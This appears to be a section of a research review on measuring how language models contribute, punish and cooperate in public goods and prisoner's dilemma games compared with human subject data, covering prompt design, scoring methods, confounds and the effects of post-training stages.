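The Zurich contribution table can be reproduced as a series of separate questions. Teo asked models what they would give if the other three players each gave a certain amount, using eleven amounts from 0 to 20. Each question was repeated 20 times, for 220 answers from each model at each temperature setting. Because the questions were separate, the models never saw the column of rising numbers that some Zurich students may have taken as a hint. But Teo's prompt also mentioned ten rounds with the same partners, which gives a selfish player who thinks ahead a reason to contribute. The Zurich students filled in their table for a game they would play once, so a matching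 prompt should describe a single round.

Scripted histories let a researcher change one thing at a time. Liu and colleagues showed models identical past records, then told them either that this was the last round or that another would follow with 99 per cent probability. The second version also stated a long-run goal, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the goal from the effect of a likely next round. A script may also attribute moves to the model that it would never have made. Records saved from real games, which Liu and colleagues also used, reduce this problem. *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026) uses a method between the two. A model plays thirty rounds against a partner with a fixed strategy, such as always cooperating, so the model's own moves shape the record but the researcher knows how the partner will respond.

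A full profile needs all three formats. Only live play shows whether a group sustains contributions, but each player's moves change what the others see next, so it is hard to tell who started a decline. One-shot answers can't replace live play, because Liu and colleagues found differences between training stages in one-shot answers that disappeared or reversed in live play.

The history of past rounds shown to the model should match what people in the human experiment could see and remember. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) gives models a record of past rounds for this reason. Other studies give models as few as two past rounds or as many as forty. In a ten-round game, the prompt can include every earlier round.

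### Sampling settings and number of runs

Temperature controls how often a model gives something other than its most probable answer. At zero, the model gives nearly the same answer every time, so repeating a question adds little. Wang and colleagues reviewed twelve published studies, which used temperatures from 0 to 1. They recommend using each developer's default, but the defaults differ (1 for GPT-4o and 0.3 for DeepSeek-V3). They found no significant effect of temperature on how consistently models made budget choices, but Teo found that it changed both the spread and the trend of contributions in repeated play. Testing at least two temperatures and reporting the results for each is therefore worthwhile.

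Players in a group influence one another, so each group counts as one independent observation, however many decisions it contains. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues ran most of their models five times, with seven players over 15 rounds, which yields 525 decisions per model but only five independent observations. They ran two of their reasoning models only once each because of the cost, so we can't tell whether the behavior in those runs is typical of the models. Teo ran 24 groups for each combination of settings, the same number as in St. Gallen.

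### Scoring contributions

It helps to report the first-round contribution separately, because no earlier rounds could have influenced it. The trend is the slope of contributions on the round number, in tokens per round. Teo also divides the decline by the first-round contribution, because a player who starts at 16 tokens has further to fall than one who starts at 4.

The response to others is the slope of the player's own contribution on the others' average contribution. For any two quantities x and y, the slope is

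b = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / Σ(x − x̄)²

where x̄ and ȳ are averages. Here x is what the others give and y is what the player gives. A slope of 1 means that the player gives one more token for each extra token from the others, and a slope of 0 means that the player ignores them. Someone who always gives 20 and someone who always gives nothing both have a slope of 0, so the slope needs the level beside it.

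This slope should be estimated from one-shot questions or scripted histories, because in live play, copies of one model may all drift downward at the same pace, which produces a positive slope even if none of them is responding to the others.

### Scoring punishment

There are two ways to score whom a player punishes, and they can give different results. Herrmann and colleagues subtract the punisher's contribution from the target's for each pair of players, then average the points spent on punishment at each value of the difference, including cases where the punisher spent nothing. They classify punishment as directed at free riding if the target contributed less than the punisher, and as antisocial otherwise.

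Teo uses the other measure, the slope of punishment received on the target's contribution, which compares targets with one another. A positive slope means that targets who gave more received more punishment, and a negative slope means the opposite.

In an invented example, one player decides how to punish three others, who gave 14, 8 and 11 tokens. Their average is 11, so their deviations are +3, −3 and 0, and the squares of these add up to 18. If the player assigns them 3, 0 and 1 points, the top of the formula is 3 × 3 + (−3) × 0 + 0 × 1 = 9, and the slope is 9/18 = +0.5. This means the player assigns, on average, half a point more punishment for each extra token given. If the player instead assigned 0, 3 and 1 points, the slope would be −0.5.

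| Punisher gave | Points to the player who gave 14 | Points to the player who gave 8 | Points to the player who gave 11 | Antisocial points | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 4 of 4 | +0.5 |
| 10 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 1 of 4 | −0.5 |
| 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 of 3 | −0.5 |
| 20 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 of 4 | +0.5 |

The two measures broadly agree when the punisher gave 10. They disagree when the punisher gave nothing and spends three points on whichever other player gave least. All three points are antisocial because the target gave more than the punisher, but the slope is negative, as it would be for someone enforcing contributions. The measures also disagree when the punisher gave 20 and mostly punishes the player who gave 14. None of that punishment is antisocial, because everyone punished gave less than the punisher, but the slope is positive.

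The profile should include both numbers, because the comparison with the punisher can be checked directly against the sixteen cities and the slope shows what incentive the targets face.

The slope is undefined when all the targets gave the same amount, which is common among copies of one model. If four copies each give 10 and one of them pays to punish another, the punishment is antisocial by definition, but it has no slope. A regression that pools different groups can also produce a misleading slope. Suppose that everyone in one group gives 15 and receives three points, and everyone in another gives 5 and receives none. The pooled slope is +0.3, although nobody in either group singled out a high contributor. Calculating the slope for each punisher's decision and then averaging the slopes avoids this second problem.

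### Scoring the response to harm

Teo measures paid retaliation by the correlation between the punishment a player receives in one round and the punishment it gives in the next. Retaliation would produce a positive correlation, but fixed habits can too. For example, three contributors might each spend one point punishing a free rider in every round, while the free rider spends one point punishing each of them. The free rider then always receives three points of punishment and gives three, and each contributor always receives one and gives one. The correlation is 1, even though no player is responding to the punishment it received.

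A near-zero correlation can also be misleading. The punishment prompts that Teo prints list what everyone gave in the current round, but not any earlier punishment. A model that saw only such a prompt could not retaliate, even if it were inclined to, because it would not know that anyone had punished it.

A cleaner test is to give the model two scripted histories that are identical except that in one it lost, say, nine tokens to punishment in the previous round. Any difference in the punishment points it then assigns shows how much more or less it pays to punish others after that loss. Any difference in its next contribution shows whether the loss makes it give less or, as with low contributors in many cities, more. Because the others' contributions are the same in both histories, conditional cooperation cannot explain either difference.

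### Faults that look like results

The program that converts a model's text into numbers sometimes fails. Teo's program recorded unreadable punishment decisions as zero points. Teo notes that this understates how much the models punish, but argues that it hardly affects the slope or the correlation because those are relative measures. That is true only if few answers are unreadable. If 40 per cent of answers become zeros at random, a true slope of +0.5 shrinks to +0.3, and a true correlation shrinks as well. An unexpectedly large number of all-zero decisions is usually a sign of this problem, and reading a sample of the raw answers can confirm it. Discarding unreadable answers is better but can still bias the results, since a model may refuse to answer mainly when the prompt asks it to punish someone. Studies should therefore report the share of invalid answers separately for each condition.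 Only four of the twelve studies that Wang and colleagues reviewed reported the share at all.

An instruction to maximise points is easy to overlook when a prompt combines it with something else. Teo's competitive prompt calls the other players rivals and also tells the model to maximise its earnings, so its effect could come from either. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) found that cooperation varied with the language of the prompt, but the Arabic and Chinese prompts also worded the objective differently. This problem can often be spotted in models' written reasons, where they cite the instruction. Rerunning the game without the instruction shows how much it affected the result.

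A model may also recognise the game and repeat what it learned about it in training. Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, raised this objection to an experiment that seemed to show models developing their own social conventions. The models played the naming game, in which paired players try to settle on the same name. Barrie and Törnberg argued that the models recognised the game's structure and reproduced conventions from their training data. In the *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025), models were asked whether they thought they were playing one partner or a whole population. They always answered one partner, although the experiment involved a population. This suggests that the models had not identified the full experiment, but a model can draw on a familiar text without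 being able to report it.

Leaving the game's name out of the prompt helps a little. The prompts of Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues open by telling the model that it is in a public goods game, which invites textbook answers. Changing the payoffs is a stronger check. *Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models* (2026) notes that the solutions to famous games appear thousands of times in training text, and uses freshly drawn payoffs so that models cannot answer from memory. In the public goods game, one could raise the return above 1, so that a player gains by contributing. A model that still gives nothing, and writes that free riding earns more, is repeating a textbook answer. The check is not very informative for a model that gives everything at any return.

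Base models raise a different problem, because they continue text instead of following instructions. Teo's prompt for them breaks off in mid-sentence, just before the number of tokens that the player puts in the pot. If a base model and an assistant then behave differently, the prompt may be the cause. Liu and colleagues avoided this by asking every checkpoint for a reason and then an action label, but a base model may pick a label regardless of the payoffs. If its choices don't change with the incentives, it may be doing this. With forty visible rounds, three of their seven base models contributed at least 98 per cent of the time at every return, and a fourth contributed about 48 per cent of the time, close to chance. Swapping the labels would help to test for label bias, because a 98 per cent rate produced by that bias should fall to about 2 per cent. Teo's prompts include another useful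 check, a sentence saying that earlier participants usually gave almost everything or almost nothing. If a base model's number simply follows that sentence, the model is copying.

A hundred answers from one model describe that model precisely, but they are more like a hundred answers from one person than one answer from each of a hundred people. Wang and colleagues compared the spread of answers across five decisions, scaled by the range of possible answers. The spread was 0.231 for people, 0.054 for GPT-4o and 0.030 for DeepSeek-V3, which gave exactly half its tokens in the public goods game every time. A group of people in which half give everything and half give nothing would have the same average contribution. Raising the temperature adds noise around a model's usual answer but does not create free riders and conditional cooperators. It is better to measure where one model falls within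 the human distribution, and to use different models when a study needs a varied population.

The last fault is that an effect can depend on the prompt's wording. For *Measuring Behavior Portability in Large Language Models*, Dong, Kunievsky and Evans (2026) wrote 40 descriptions of each of seven games, keeping each game's payoffs the same. They fitted a simple equation that predicts a model's choices from the payoffs, using some of the descriptions, then tested it on a description left out of the fitting. As a benchmark, they fitted a second equation directly to choices under that description. Their score runs from 0, when both equations work equally well by any standard, to 1, when they have nothing in common. It averaged 0.052 for choices between lotteries and 0.464 for the public goods game. A small change in behaviour can produce a high score, since a model that always gives 10 tokens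 under one description and 11 under another could score 1. Still, a pattern measured with one prompt may not hold with another. Asking models to reason step by step lowered the public goods score by only 13.5 per cent. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, was among the steadiest in three other games, but Dong and colleagues did not test it on the public goods game.

Small changes to the prompt can also affect the results. In a game where two players must pick the same option without communicating, *GT-HarmBench* found that shuffling the order of the options lowered success by 10.5 percentage points on average, though by only 3 to 6 points for GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet. *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025) reports that contributions in a public goods game often fell faster when the prompt was in Vietnamese than when it was in English. In Teo's tests, the slope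 of punishment varied substantially across the four names for the same sanction. The remedy is to run every measure under several wordings and report each result, not just the average. If the slope of punishment is positive when the prompt uses "punish" and negative when it uses "deduct", the average could wrongly suggest that the model punishes without regard to contributions.

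## How models' contributions and punishment compare with people's

Teo kept closest to the rules used with human players, running the sixteen-city game on Qwen 2.5, a family of open models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Teo varied the size of the model (from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts), the temperature, and the precision of the stored parameters. Teo also tested both base and instruction-tuned models, with neutral, cooperative or competitive prompts. None of the 360 combinations reproduced the contributions of the students in St. Gallen.

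### Contributions over ten rounds

When the students could not punish, their contributions fell by 0.91 tokens a round. The models' average contributions rose slightly at every size, by 0.13 to 0.24 tokens a round. Contributions fell in only a few combinations, all of them 3B models with the competitive prompt, and by at most 0.63 tokens a round.

The models also differed from the students in how much they gave, not only in the trend. Teo measured this difference with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. The average distance was between 0.40 and 0.52 at every model size, and the 32B models were closest to the students. A distance of 0.40 means that, for some number of tokens, the share of models giving that many or fewer differed from the share of students by 40 percentage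 points.

Larger models responded to others more as people do. In Teo's one-shot questions, the slope was 0.12 to 0.23 for the 1.5B model, depending on temperature, 0.25 to 0.34 for the 7B model, and 0.47 to 0.70 for the 32B model. Teo compares these with slopes of 0.5 to 0.7 for human conditional cooperators, which only the 32B model reaches. The average Zurich student, with free riders included, had a slope of 0.425, so the 7B model is not so far from ordinary people. The standard errors for the 7B model are also large (0.16 to 0.18), so its true slope could be anywhere from about zero to the human range.

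The 32B model responds to others much as people do, but its contributions do not decline over the rounds as people's do. Teo's explanation is that a model associates each type of game with a fixed depth of reasoning and does not revise its expectations as the rounds go by. The flat trend alone does not establish this, because contributions can also stay level when players respond to earlier rounds. For example, if four copies of a model start at 8 tokens and then each give 4 tokens plus half of the others' average contribution in the previous round, they will stay at 8, because 4 + 0.5 × 8 = 8. The average Zurich student gives only about 1 token when the others give nothing, so a group of such students falls to 1.7. With the neutral prompt, the instruction-tuned 32B model gave 8.0 tokens in the last round. It may differ from people mainly in how much it gives when its groupmates give nothing,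 which its answers to Teo's one-shot questions could show.

Behaviour in the last round is better evidence for Teo's view. The 32B model gave its usual amount at every temperature but one, even when told that the round was the last. It gave 1.8 to 3.3 tokens more when each round had an 80 per cent chance of being followed by another than when the game had a known end. So its contributions depended on whether the game had a known end, but not on how many rounds were left. The smaller models did not distinguish between the two kinds of game.

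### Punishment in the same game

Teo's punishment results come from instruction-tuned models with the neutral prompt. In the table, a positive slope means that high contributors received more punishment.

| Size | Last-round tokens, no punishment | Last-round tokens, with punishment | Change | Slope, all rounds | Slope, round 1 | Retaliation correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 9.8 | 9.5 | −0.25 | +0.07 | +0.13 | +0.02 |
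| 1.5B | 13.0 | 10.8 | −2.20 | +0.62 | +1.41 | +0.02 |
| 3B | 11.5 | 9.1 | −2.32 | −0.01 | +0.01 | −0.03 |
| 7B | 15.6 | 13.6 | −1.97 | +0.54 | −0.54 | −0.13 |
| 14B | 12.5 | 10.3 | −2.18 | +0.41 | +1.04 | +0.12 |
| 32B | 8.0 | 7.5 | −0.51 | −0.25 | −0.30 | +0.04 |

Punishment lowered the models' last-round contributions at every model size. Teo reports that people's contributions rose by about 12 tokens, from 3.0 to 15.2, which makes the models look very unlike people. The models are closer to people in the cities where punishment did not help. Students in Riyadh averaged 7.6 tokens without punishment and 6.9 with it, close to the 32B model's 8.0 and 7.5. Muscat's averages, 10.0 and 9.9, are close to the 0.5B model's.

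These matches are weaker than they look, because the city figures are averages over ten rounds and the model figures are for the last round only. Students' contributions tended to fall over time only when they could not punish, so punishment probably had a more favourable effect in the last round than the ten-round averages suggest, even in Riyadh and Muscat. The four middle-sized models' contributions fell by two tokens, far more than any city's average did. The match with Muscat may also be a coincidence, since a model that picked random numbers between 0 and 20 would average 10 too.

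A much larger human experiment also suggests that the models are unusual. *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games* (Alsobay, 2025) reports on 7,100 people who played under 360 sets of rules, which differed in features such as the number of rounds and whether players could communicate. Punishment consistently raised contributions. Its effect on earnings ranged from a 43 per cent gain to a 44 per cent loss, so even a large change in a model's earnings, in either direction, could fall within the human range.

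The 1.5B, 7B and 14B models punish higher contributors more, which Teo likens to the antisocial punishment that Herrmann and colleagues found. But Teo's slope compares targets with one another, and on that basis Andrews found no city with this pattern, even among those with the most antisocial punishment. The 32B model mostly punishes low contributors, so its slope has the same sign as in most cities.

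Punishing high contributors should discourage contributions, and the three models that did this lost about two tokens each. But the 3B model lost slightly more, even though its punishment was unrelated to what people gave, so whom the models punished cannot fully explain the losses.

Teo also argues that the punishment of high contributors can't be revenge, because it appears in the first round, before anyone has been punished. The 1.5B and 14B models did punish high contributors in the first round. The 7B model's slope was −0.54 in the first round and +0.54 over all rounds, so either something changed during play or the measure is very noisy. The near-zero retaliation correlations do not rule out revenge, since the models may not have known about earlier punishment.

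Contributions could depend more on what the prompt called the sanction than on whether there was one. The figures in the table come from prompts that called it a "deduction". When the prompt called it "points", the 14B model contributed 5.9 tokens in the last round, less than half of what it gave with no sanction. When the prompt called it a "fee", the 7B model gave 16.0 tokens, slightly more than with no sanction. The word "punishment" produced the highest contributions at three of the four sizes tested, so harsh wording did not cause the low contributions.

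Teo regards the targeting slopes as a secondary result that needs replication, because they change direction with model size and vary with the wording. Some answers were unreadable, so the recorded amounts of punishment are lower bounds. All the models came from one family, so another developer's 32B model might behave differently.

### Rewards instead of punishment

In the experiment by Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues, all seven players were copies of one model. Those who chose the group with sanctions could spend up to 20 additional tokens per round to reward or punish each other. Each token spent gave the recipient one token as a reward or took away three as punishment. The human figures come from the German experiment by Gürerk, Irlenbusch and Rockenbach.

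| Player | Tokens given | Chose sanctions | Gave 15 or more | Gave 5 or fewer | Punishments per reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 18.3 | 93% | 86% | near 0% by the end | 1.66 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 100% | 92% | 0% | 0.06 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 59% | 83% | 0% | 0.50 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 98% | 77% | 0% | 0.05 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 98% | 53% | 0% | 0.00 |
| o3-mini, high | 12.6 | 70% | 66% | 30% | 0.88 |
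| o3-mini, medium | 11.1 | 100% | 11% | 0% | 0.71 |
| o3-mini, low | 9.3 | 43% | 0% | 7% | 0.22 |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 48% | 44% | 51% | 0.08 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28% | 24% | 69% | 0.60 |

Llama-3.3-70B, a model from Meta, gave almost exactly what people gave, but it must have chosen the group with sanctions almost from the start. Its shares in the table cover all 15 rounds, while the human shares are from the final rounds, after most people had moved to that group.

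GPT-4o-mini spent about 40 per cent of its time in the group without sanctions, yet it always gave more than 5 tokens. Most of Teo's models also kept contributing when nobody could punish them, which may be one reason why sanctions have less effect on models than on people.

People punished more often than they rewarded, while every model did the reverse. The ratio hides how much punishment there was, though, because a model that hands out many rewards has a low ratio however much it also spends on punishment. Earnings give a rough estimate. With no contributions or sanctions, each player ends a round with 40 tokens. Every token contributed adds 0.6 to the group's total. A reward only moves a token from one player to another, whereas each token spent on punishment destroys four. Per player, therefore,

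average earnings = 40 + 0.6 × contribution − 4 × tokens spent on punishment

The Llama agents gave 18.71 tokens and earned 46.83, which implies that each spent about 1.1 tokens per round on punishment. The same calculation gives 1.9 tokens for GPT-4o-mini, 2.6 for o3-mini at its high reasoning setting and almost nothing for GPT-4o.

The five reasoning entries in the table, from OpenAI's o1 and o3-mini series, gave less on average than any of the four ordinary models. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues describe four patterns over time:

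- Cooperation grew among the four ordinary models, and most of them chose the group with sanctions almost every time.
- The contributions of o1-mini declined toward zero as it abandoned the group with sanctions.
- At its low and medium settings, o3-mini kept to a fixed amount, often 10 tokens, whatever happened.
- Contributions by o1-preview and by o3-mini at its high setting swung up and down, although each of these ran only once.

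Of the models' patterns, o1-mini's declining contributions are most like those of human groups without punishment. People rarely contribute a fixed 10 tokens. Changing the payoffs and writing the prompt as a story left the contrast between Llama-3.3-70B and o1-mini largely intact.

The agents may prefer rewards partly because they are playing with copies of themselves. If all seven players reward each other equally, each gets back what it spends. But agents also avoided peer punishment in *Internal vs. External* (2026), where groups discussed what rules to adopt in three simulated environments. In 30 runs, no group proposed that members should pay to punish one another. They instead proposed penalties that the simulation or an overseer would impose. Human participants in the sixteen cities had no overseer to rely on, so it is unclear whether people with the same choice would have proposed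 anything different.

Models do not always hold back from punishing. *Validating Generative Agent-Based Models of Social Norm Enforcement* (2025) copies a human experiment in which a bystander can pay to punish someone for selfish behavior. Only agents given individual personas in the prompt declined to punish. The bystander in that game can only punish or do nothing, so a model inclined to reward cannot do so.

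The same study compared how people and agents reacted to the threat of exclusion. People's contributions rose from an average of 17.5 in the basic game to 42.9 when players could gossip about and ostracise each other. Contributions rose much less, from 24.5 to 32.4, among agents given no persona or instruction to consider others' thoughts. But they rose from 12.5 to 35.8 when the prompt combined social and strategic reasoning. So how much a threat changes a model's contributions depends heavily on what the model is prompted to think about.

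### Twenty-five models against human averages

*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) makes the widest comparison, covering 25 models from seven companies and 38 games. In the ten cooperation games, which include four prisoner's dilemmas and three public goods games, cooperation ranged from 1.5 per cent of decisions for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6. For comparison, Affonso cites human averages of 37 per cent cooperation in one-shot prisoner's dilemmas and contributions of 37.7 per cent of the endowment in public goods games.

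The human averages fall near the middle of the models' range, but they do not measure quite the same thing. Most of the models' games lasted ten rounds, and the published rates combine all ten cooperation games. The models also faced different opponents. Nine of the larger models played only against fixed strategies such as tit for tat, while the other sixteen also played one another, including some that almost never cooperated. Claude Opus 4.6's opponents had cooperated in 72 per cent of the previous rounds it could respond to, compared with 50 per cent for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. If Haiku had faced the same mix of cooperation and defection as Opus, the gap between their cooperation rates would shrink by nearly half. However, the opponents' behaviour differed partly because they were responding to how each model played.

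Affonso's figures for how models responded to the other player's last move are more informative than the overall rates. The table shows some of these response figures as percentages.

| Model | Overall | After the other cooperated | After the other defected | Last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 71.5 | 92.8 | 4.5 | 56.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 56.2 | 77.5 | 2.8 | 0.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 53.7 | 72.2 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
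| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 49.4 | 70.7 | 7.4 | – |
| DeepSeek R1 | 36.6 | 50.7 | 22.8 | – |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 19.9 | 14.3 | 22.2 | – |
| GPT-5 Nano | 1.5 | 2.1 | 1.0 | 0.5 |

All but one of the 25 models cooperated more after the other player cooperated than after it defected, as most people do. Many also retaliated by sharply withdrawing cooperation. Affonso describes the Gemini 3 models as grudge-holders because they almost never cooperated after a defection. But these figures are based only on the previous round, so they can't distinguish a lasting grudge from tit for tat, which would return to cooperation as soon as the other player did.

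In the last round of repeated prisoner's dilemmas, people typically cooperate 10 to 20 per cent of the time. Of the nine models for which Affonso lists last-round figures, the four Claude models cooperated more than that, at 32 to 59 per cent, and the five models from Google and OpenAI cooperated less, at 1.5 per cent or below. Affonso suggests that Claude models may treat cooperation as valuable in itself, but notes that they may instead be failing to apply backward induction.

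Llama-3.3-70B was the only one of the 25 models that cooperated more after defection than after cooperation, though the difference was slight. The same model gave more than people in the experiment by Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues. GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3 also appear in both studies, and the three models rank differently in each. In the game with sanctions, Llama-3.3-70B gave 94 per cent of its endowment, GPT-4o-mini 74 per cent and DeepSeek-V3 72 per cent. In Affonso's games, their cooperation rates were 20, 50 and 31 per cent respectively.

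The games differ in several ways that could explain this. In the public goods game, the prompt names the game and asks for an amount, and players can reward each other. In the prisoner's dilemma, the options are labelled with arbitrary letters, and neither is called cooperation. Llama-3.3-70B may cooperate when the prompt makes clear what the game is about and choose almost arbitrarily when it sees only letters and numbers. Whatever the reason, it would be misleading to call the model cooperative or uncooperative without naming the game.

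Affonso's battery includes a game in which a third party can punish, but the published tables don't report its results separately. More recent punishment games only partly fill this gap. In *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows* (2026), players draw on a shared resource and can then pay one token to take two from another player. The prompt permits them to sanction those "who over-extracted". This wording suggests whom to punish, so the game is a poor test of whether models would choose to punish cooperators. *When Transparency Backfires* (2026), published in November, gives one player the power to fine the others, who can't fine that player back. Such a game can show how a model uses authority, but not whether ordinary members of a group will punish each other.

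### Prompt language, assigned identity and the developer's country

If models absorb social norms from text, prompting them in another language might bring out the norms of that language's speakers. *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* compared English and Vietnamese prompts in a three-player public goods game. In each of ten rounds, players gave either 10 tokens or nothing. Contribution rates started at roughly 40 to 60 per cent and then declined, further in Vietnamese than in English. Language affected GPT-4o the most and Mistral Large the least.

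Both the starting level and the decline look more like human play than Teo's results do. But the experiment assigned the agents cooperative or selfish personalities, and those told to be selfish contributed between 0 and 2 per cent of the time, so a starting average near one half may just reflect the mix of personalities. Without a matching experiment in Vietnam, we also can't tell whether the lower contributions in Vietnamese are closer to what Vietnamese people would do.

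The paper attributes its language effects to "linguistic-cultural priming". Many of the same researchers are more cautious in *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, which tests five newer models on a repeated prisoner's dilemma in five languages. The most cooperative language differed from model to model, whereas one would expect more consistency if each language evoked its speakers' norms. Cooperation also changed when the researchers multiplied all the payoffs by a constant, which leaves the incentives unchanged. Grok 4.20's cooperation rate ranged from 27 to 91 per cent, so the same model could appear less cooperative than the human average or far more cooperative, depending on the payoff scale.

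Telling a model that it is cooperative can also make it cooperate less. The researchers told each agent either that it was cooperative or that it was selfish. At all but the two smallest payoff scales, Qwen3 235B cooperated 68 percentage points less when told that it was cooperative. Grok cooperated 30 points less, while Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite cooperated about 20 points more. The researchers don't identify the cause, but some models may have taken "cooperative" to mean helping the police, because the prompt describes a criminal interrogation.

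Assigning a model a nationality leaves even more to its interpretation. *LLMs Model Non-WEIRD Populations* (2025) runs economic experiments on "synthetic cultural agents", which are models prompted with the profile of a particular society. (WEIRD stands for Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic.) A natural extension would be to tell a model that it is a student in Athens or Boston and have it play the sixteen-city game. If the "Athenian" agents punished high contributors more than the "Bostonian" agents did, they might just be repeating the well-known results from 2008, so the test should include cities whose results have never been published.

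The developer's country is also a poor guide to a model's behavior. Affonso's overall rates average 39.5 per cent for 21 American models, 39.0 for three Chinese models and 37.5 for the one French model. Among the sixteen models that played one another, the twelve American ones averaged 28 per cent and the three Chinese ones 39, but the American models ranged from 1.5 to 57 per cent. Teo's Qwen models also don't behave like the students in Chengdu, who gave much more when they could punish.

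### The nearest human groups

The table gives the nearest human match for several models on each measure of the norm profile. Only the Qwen 2.5 models played by rules that closely follow those of a human experiment with punishment.

| Model | Level of contribution | Response to others | Whom it punishes | Response to harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 32B | Near Riyadh's averages, but without a decline | Human conditional cooperators | Low contributors, as in most cities | Paid retaliation not properly tested |
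| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, 7B and 14B | Above every city without punishment | Weaker than the Zurich average (14B not reported) | High contributors, as in no city | Paid retaliation not properly tested |
| Llama-3.3-70B | German students with sanctions; below people in Affonso's games | Slightly reversed; no human group | Mostly rewards, unlike people | Cooperates slightly more after a defection |
| o1-mini | Declines, like human groups without punishment | Not measured separately | Targets not reported | Not measured separately |
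| Claude Opus 4.6 | Above the human average | Conditional, like most people | Not measured | Withdraws after a defection |
| GPT-5 Nano | Far below the human average | Almost none, like a human free rider | Not measured | Defects whatever the other does |

Some of the closest matches are between a model and one type of person, not a whole population. GPT-5 Nano behaves like the free riders among the Zurich students, but no city in the human data is made up only of free riders. A group of identical Qwen 2.5 32B agents contains only conditional cooperators, while most human groups also include some free riders.

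A match with people on one measure is also weak evidence of a match on the others. DeepSeek R1's overall cooperation rate of 36.6 per cent is almost the same as the human average for one-shot prisoner's dilemmas, and Ministral 14B's is just as close at 37.5 per cent. Both cooperated about half the time after the other player had cooperated and nearly a quarter of the time after a defection. Claude Haiku 4.5 has a similar overall rate (39.8 per cent), but it cooperated 68.5 per cent of the time after cooperation and only 5.1 per cent after a defection.

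## What instruction and preference training change

Comparing finished models cannot show what their post-training did. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5 Nano have cooperation rates 70 percentage points apart, but differences in developer, size, base training or post-training could each explain the gap. Two checkpoints from the same model lineage share their size and base training, so the training between them is the main explanation for any difference in how they play.

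Base models of the same size can differ greatly in how often they cooperate. In public goods games with forty visible rounds, the Llama 3.1 8B base model contributed 98 per cent of the time and the Qwen3 8B base model about 16 per cent. Assistants built on these two models might differ for that reason alone.

Comparing stages within a lineage has limits too, because stages with the same name can contain different training. Kouwenhoven, van der Meer and van Duijn (2026), in *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models*, note that Llama 3's instruct models went through both supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and DPO, while K2-V2's went through SFT alone. A comparison of "base" with "instruct" therefore measures the combined effect of all the training in between.

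### Seven lineages at three stages

Liu and colleagues compared three checkpoints in each of seven open lineages: the base model, the model after SFT, and a later checkpoint they call Aligned. To produce the Aligned checkpoint, four lineages used DPO (Olmo 3, SmolLM2, Zephyr and Tülu 3), two used RLHF (InternLM2 and Nemotron-Cascade), and DeepSeekMath used reinforcement learning for mathematics, which is not preference training.

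Copies of one checkpoint played each other in seven games. Besides the public goods game, there were:

- a resource game, in which players take more or less from a common pool
- a three-player prisoner's dilemma, in which each can pay to benefit the others
- a volunteer's dilemma, in which one volunteer is enough to benefit everyone
- a joint project that pays only if enough players join
- a trust game between an investor and two trustees
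- the traveler's dilemma, in which two players each claim an amount of money.

The first six games, including the public goods game, each offer two options, so their cooperation rates can be averaged. The models played 84 payoff settings in all. For each setting, they played five runs of 200 rounds in which they could see two rounds of history, and five more in which they could see forty.

Showing models forty rounds of history instead of two lowered average cooperation by 1.2 percentage points in base models, 8.1 points after SFT and 10.9 points at the Aligned stage. In *The Memory Curse*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) had earlier given that name to the loss of cooperation with longer histories. The drop was 9.8 points larger in the Aligned models than in the base models, and 6.9 of those points were already present after SFT. These figures suggest that imitating example answers during SFT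 contributes more to the change than preference training, which rewards answers that judges like.

However, the averages come from only seven lineages, which vary a great deal. Based on that variation, the 95 per cent interval for the extra loss after SFT is 0.2 to 13.7 points, which barely excludes zero. For Aligned models compared with base models, the interval is 2.9 to 16.7 points. For the further change from SFT to Aligned, it runs from a loss of 6.9 points to a gain of 1.2, so it includes zero.

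With forty visible rounds, the post-trained models also contributed less in the public goods game at every rate of return. The table shows how often players contributed, in per cent.

| Stage | Return 0.8 | Return 0.6 | Return 0.5 | Return 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 59.8 | 58.6 | 57.1 | 57.2 |
| SFT | 43.2 | 38.6 | 35.4 | 33.7 |
| Aligned | 42.2 | 38.7 | 35.6 | 31.4 |

The net cost of contributing one token rises from 0.2 in the first column to 0.6 in the last. Across that range, the base models' contributions hardly changed, while contributions at the other two stages fell by about ten points.

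### Are the base models cooperative?

The results for single lineages cast doubt on the conclusion these averages suggest, that base models are cooperative and post-training makes them more selfish. In the next table, the contribution rates are averages across the four returns with forty visible rounds, and the history effects cover all six two-option games.

| Lineage | Contributions: base | SFT | Aligned | History effect: base | SFT | Aligned |
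|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2 1.7B | 100% | 38% | 36% | 0.0 | −16.1 | −18.1 |
| DeepSeekMath 7B | 99% | 36% | 4% | +0.9 | −5.6 | −9.7 |
| Tülu 3 8B | 98% | 38% | 30% | +1.4 | −6.0 | −12.9 |
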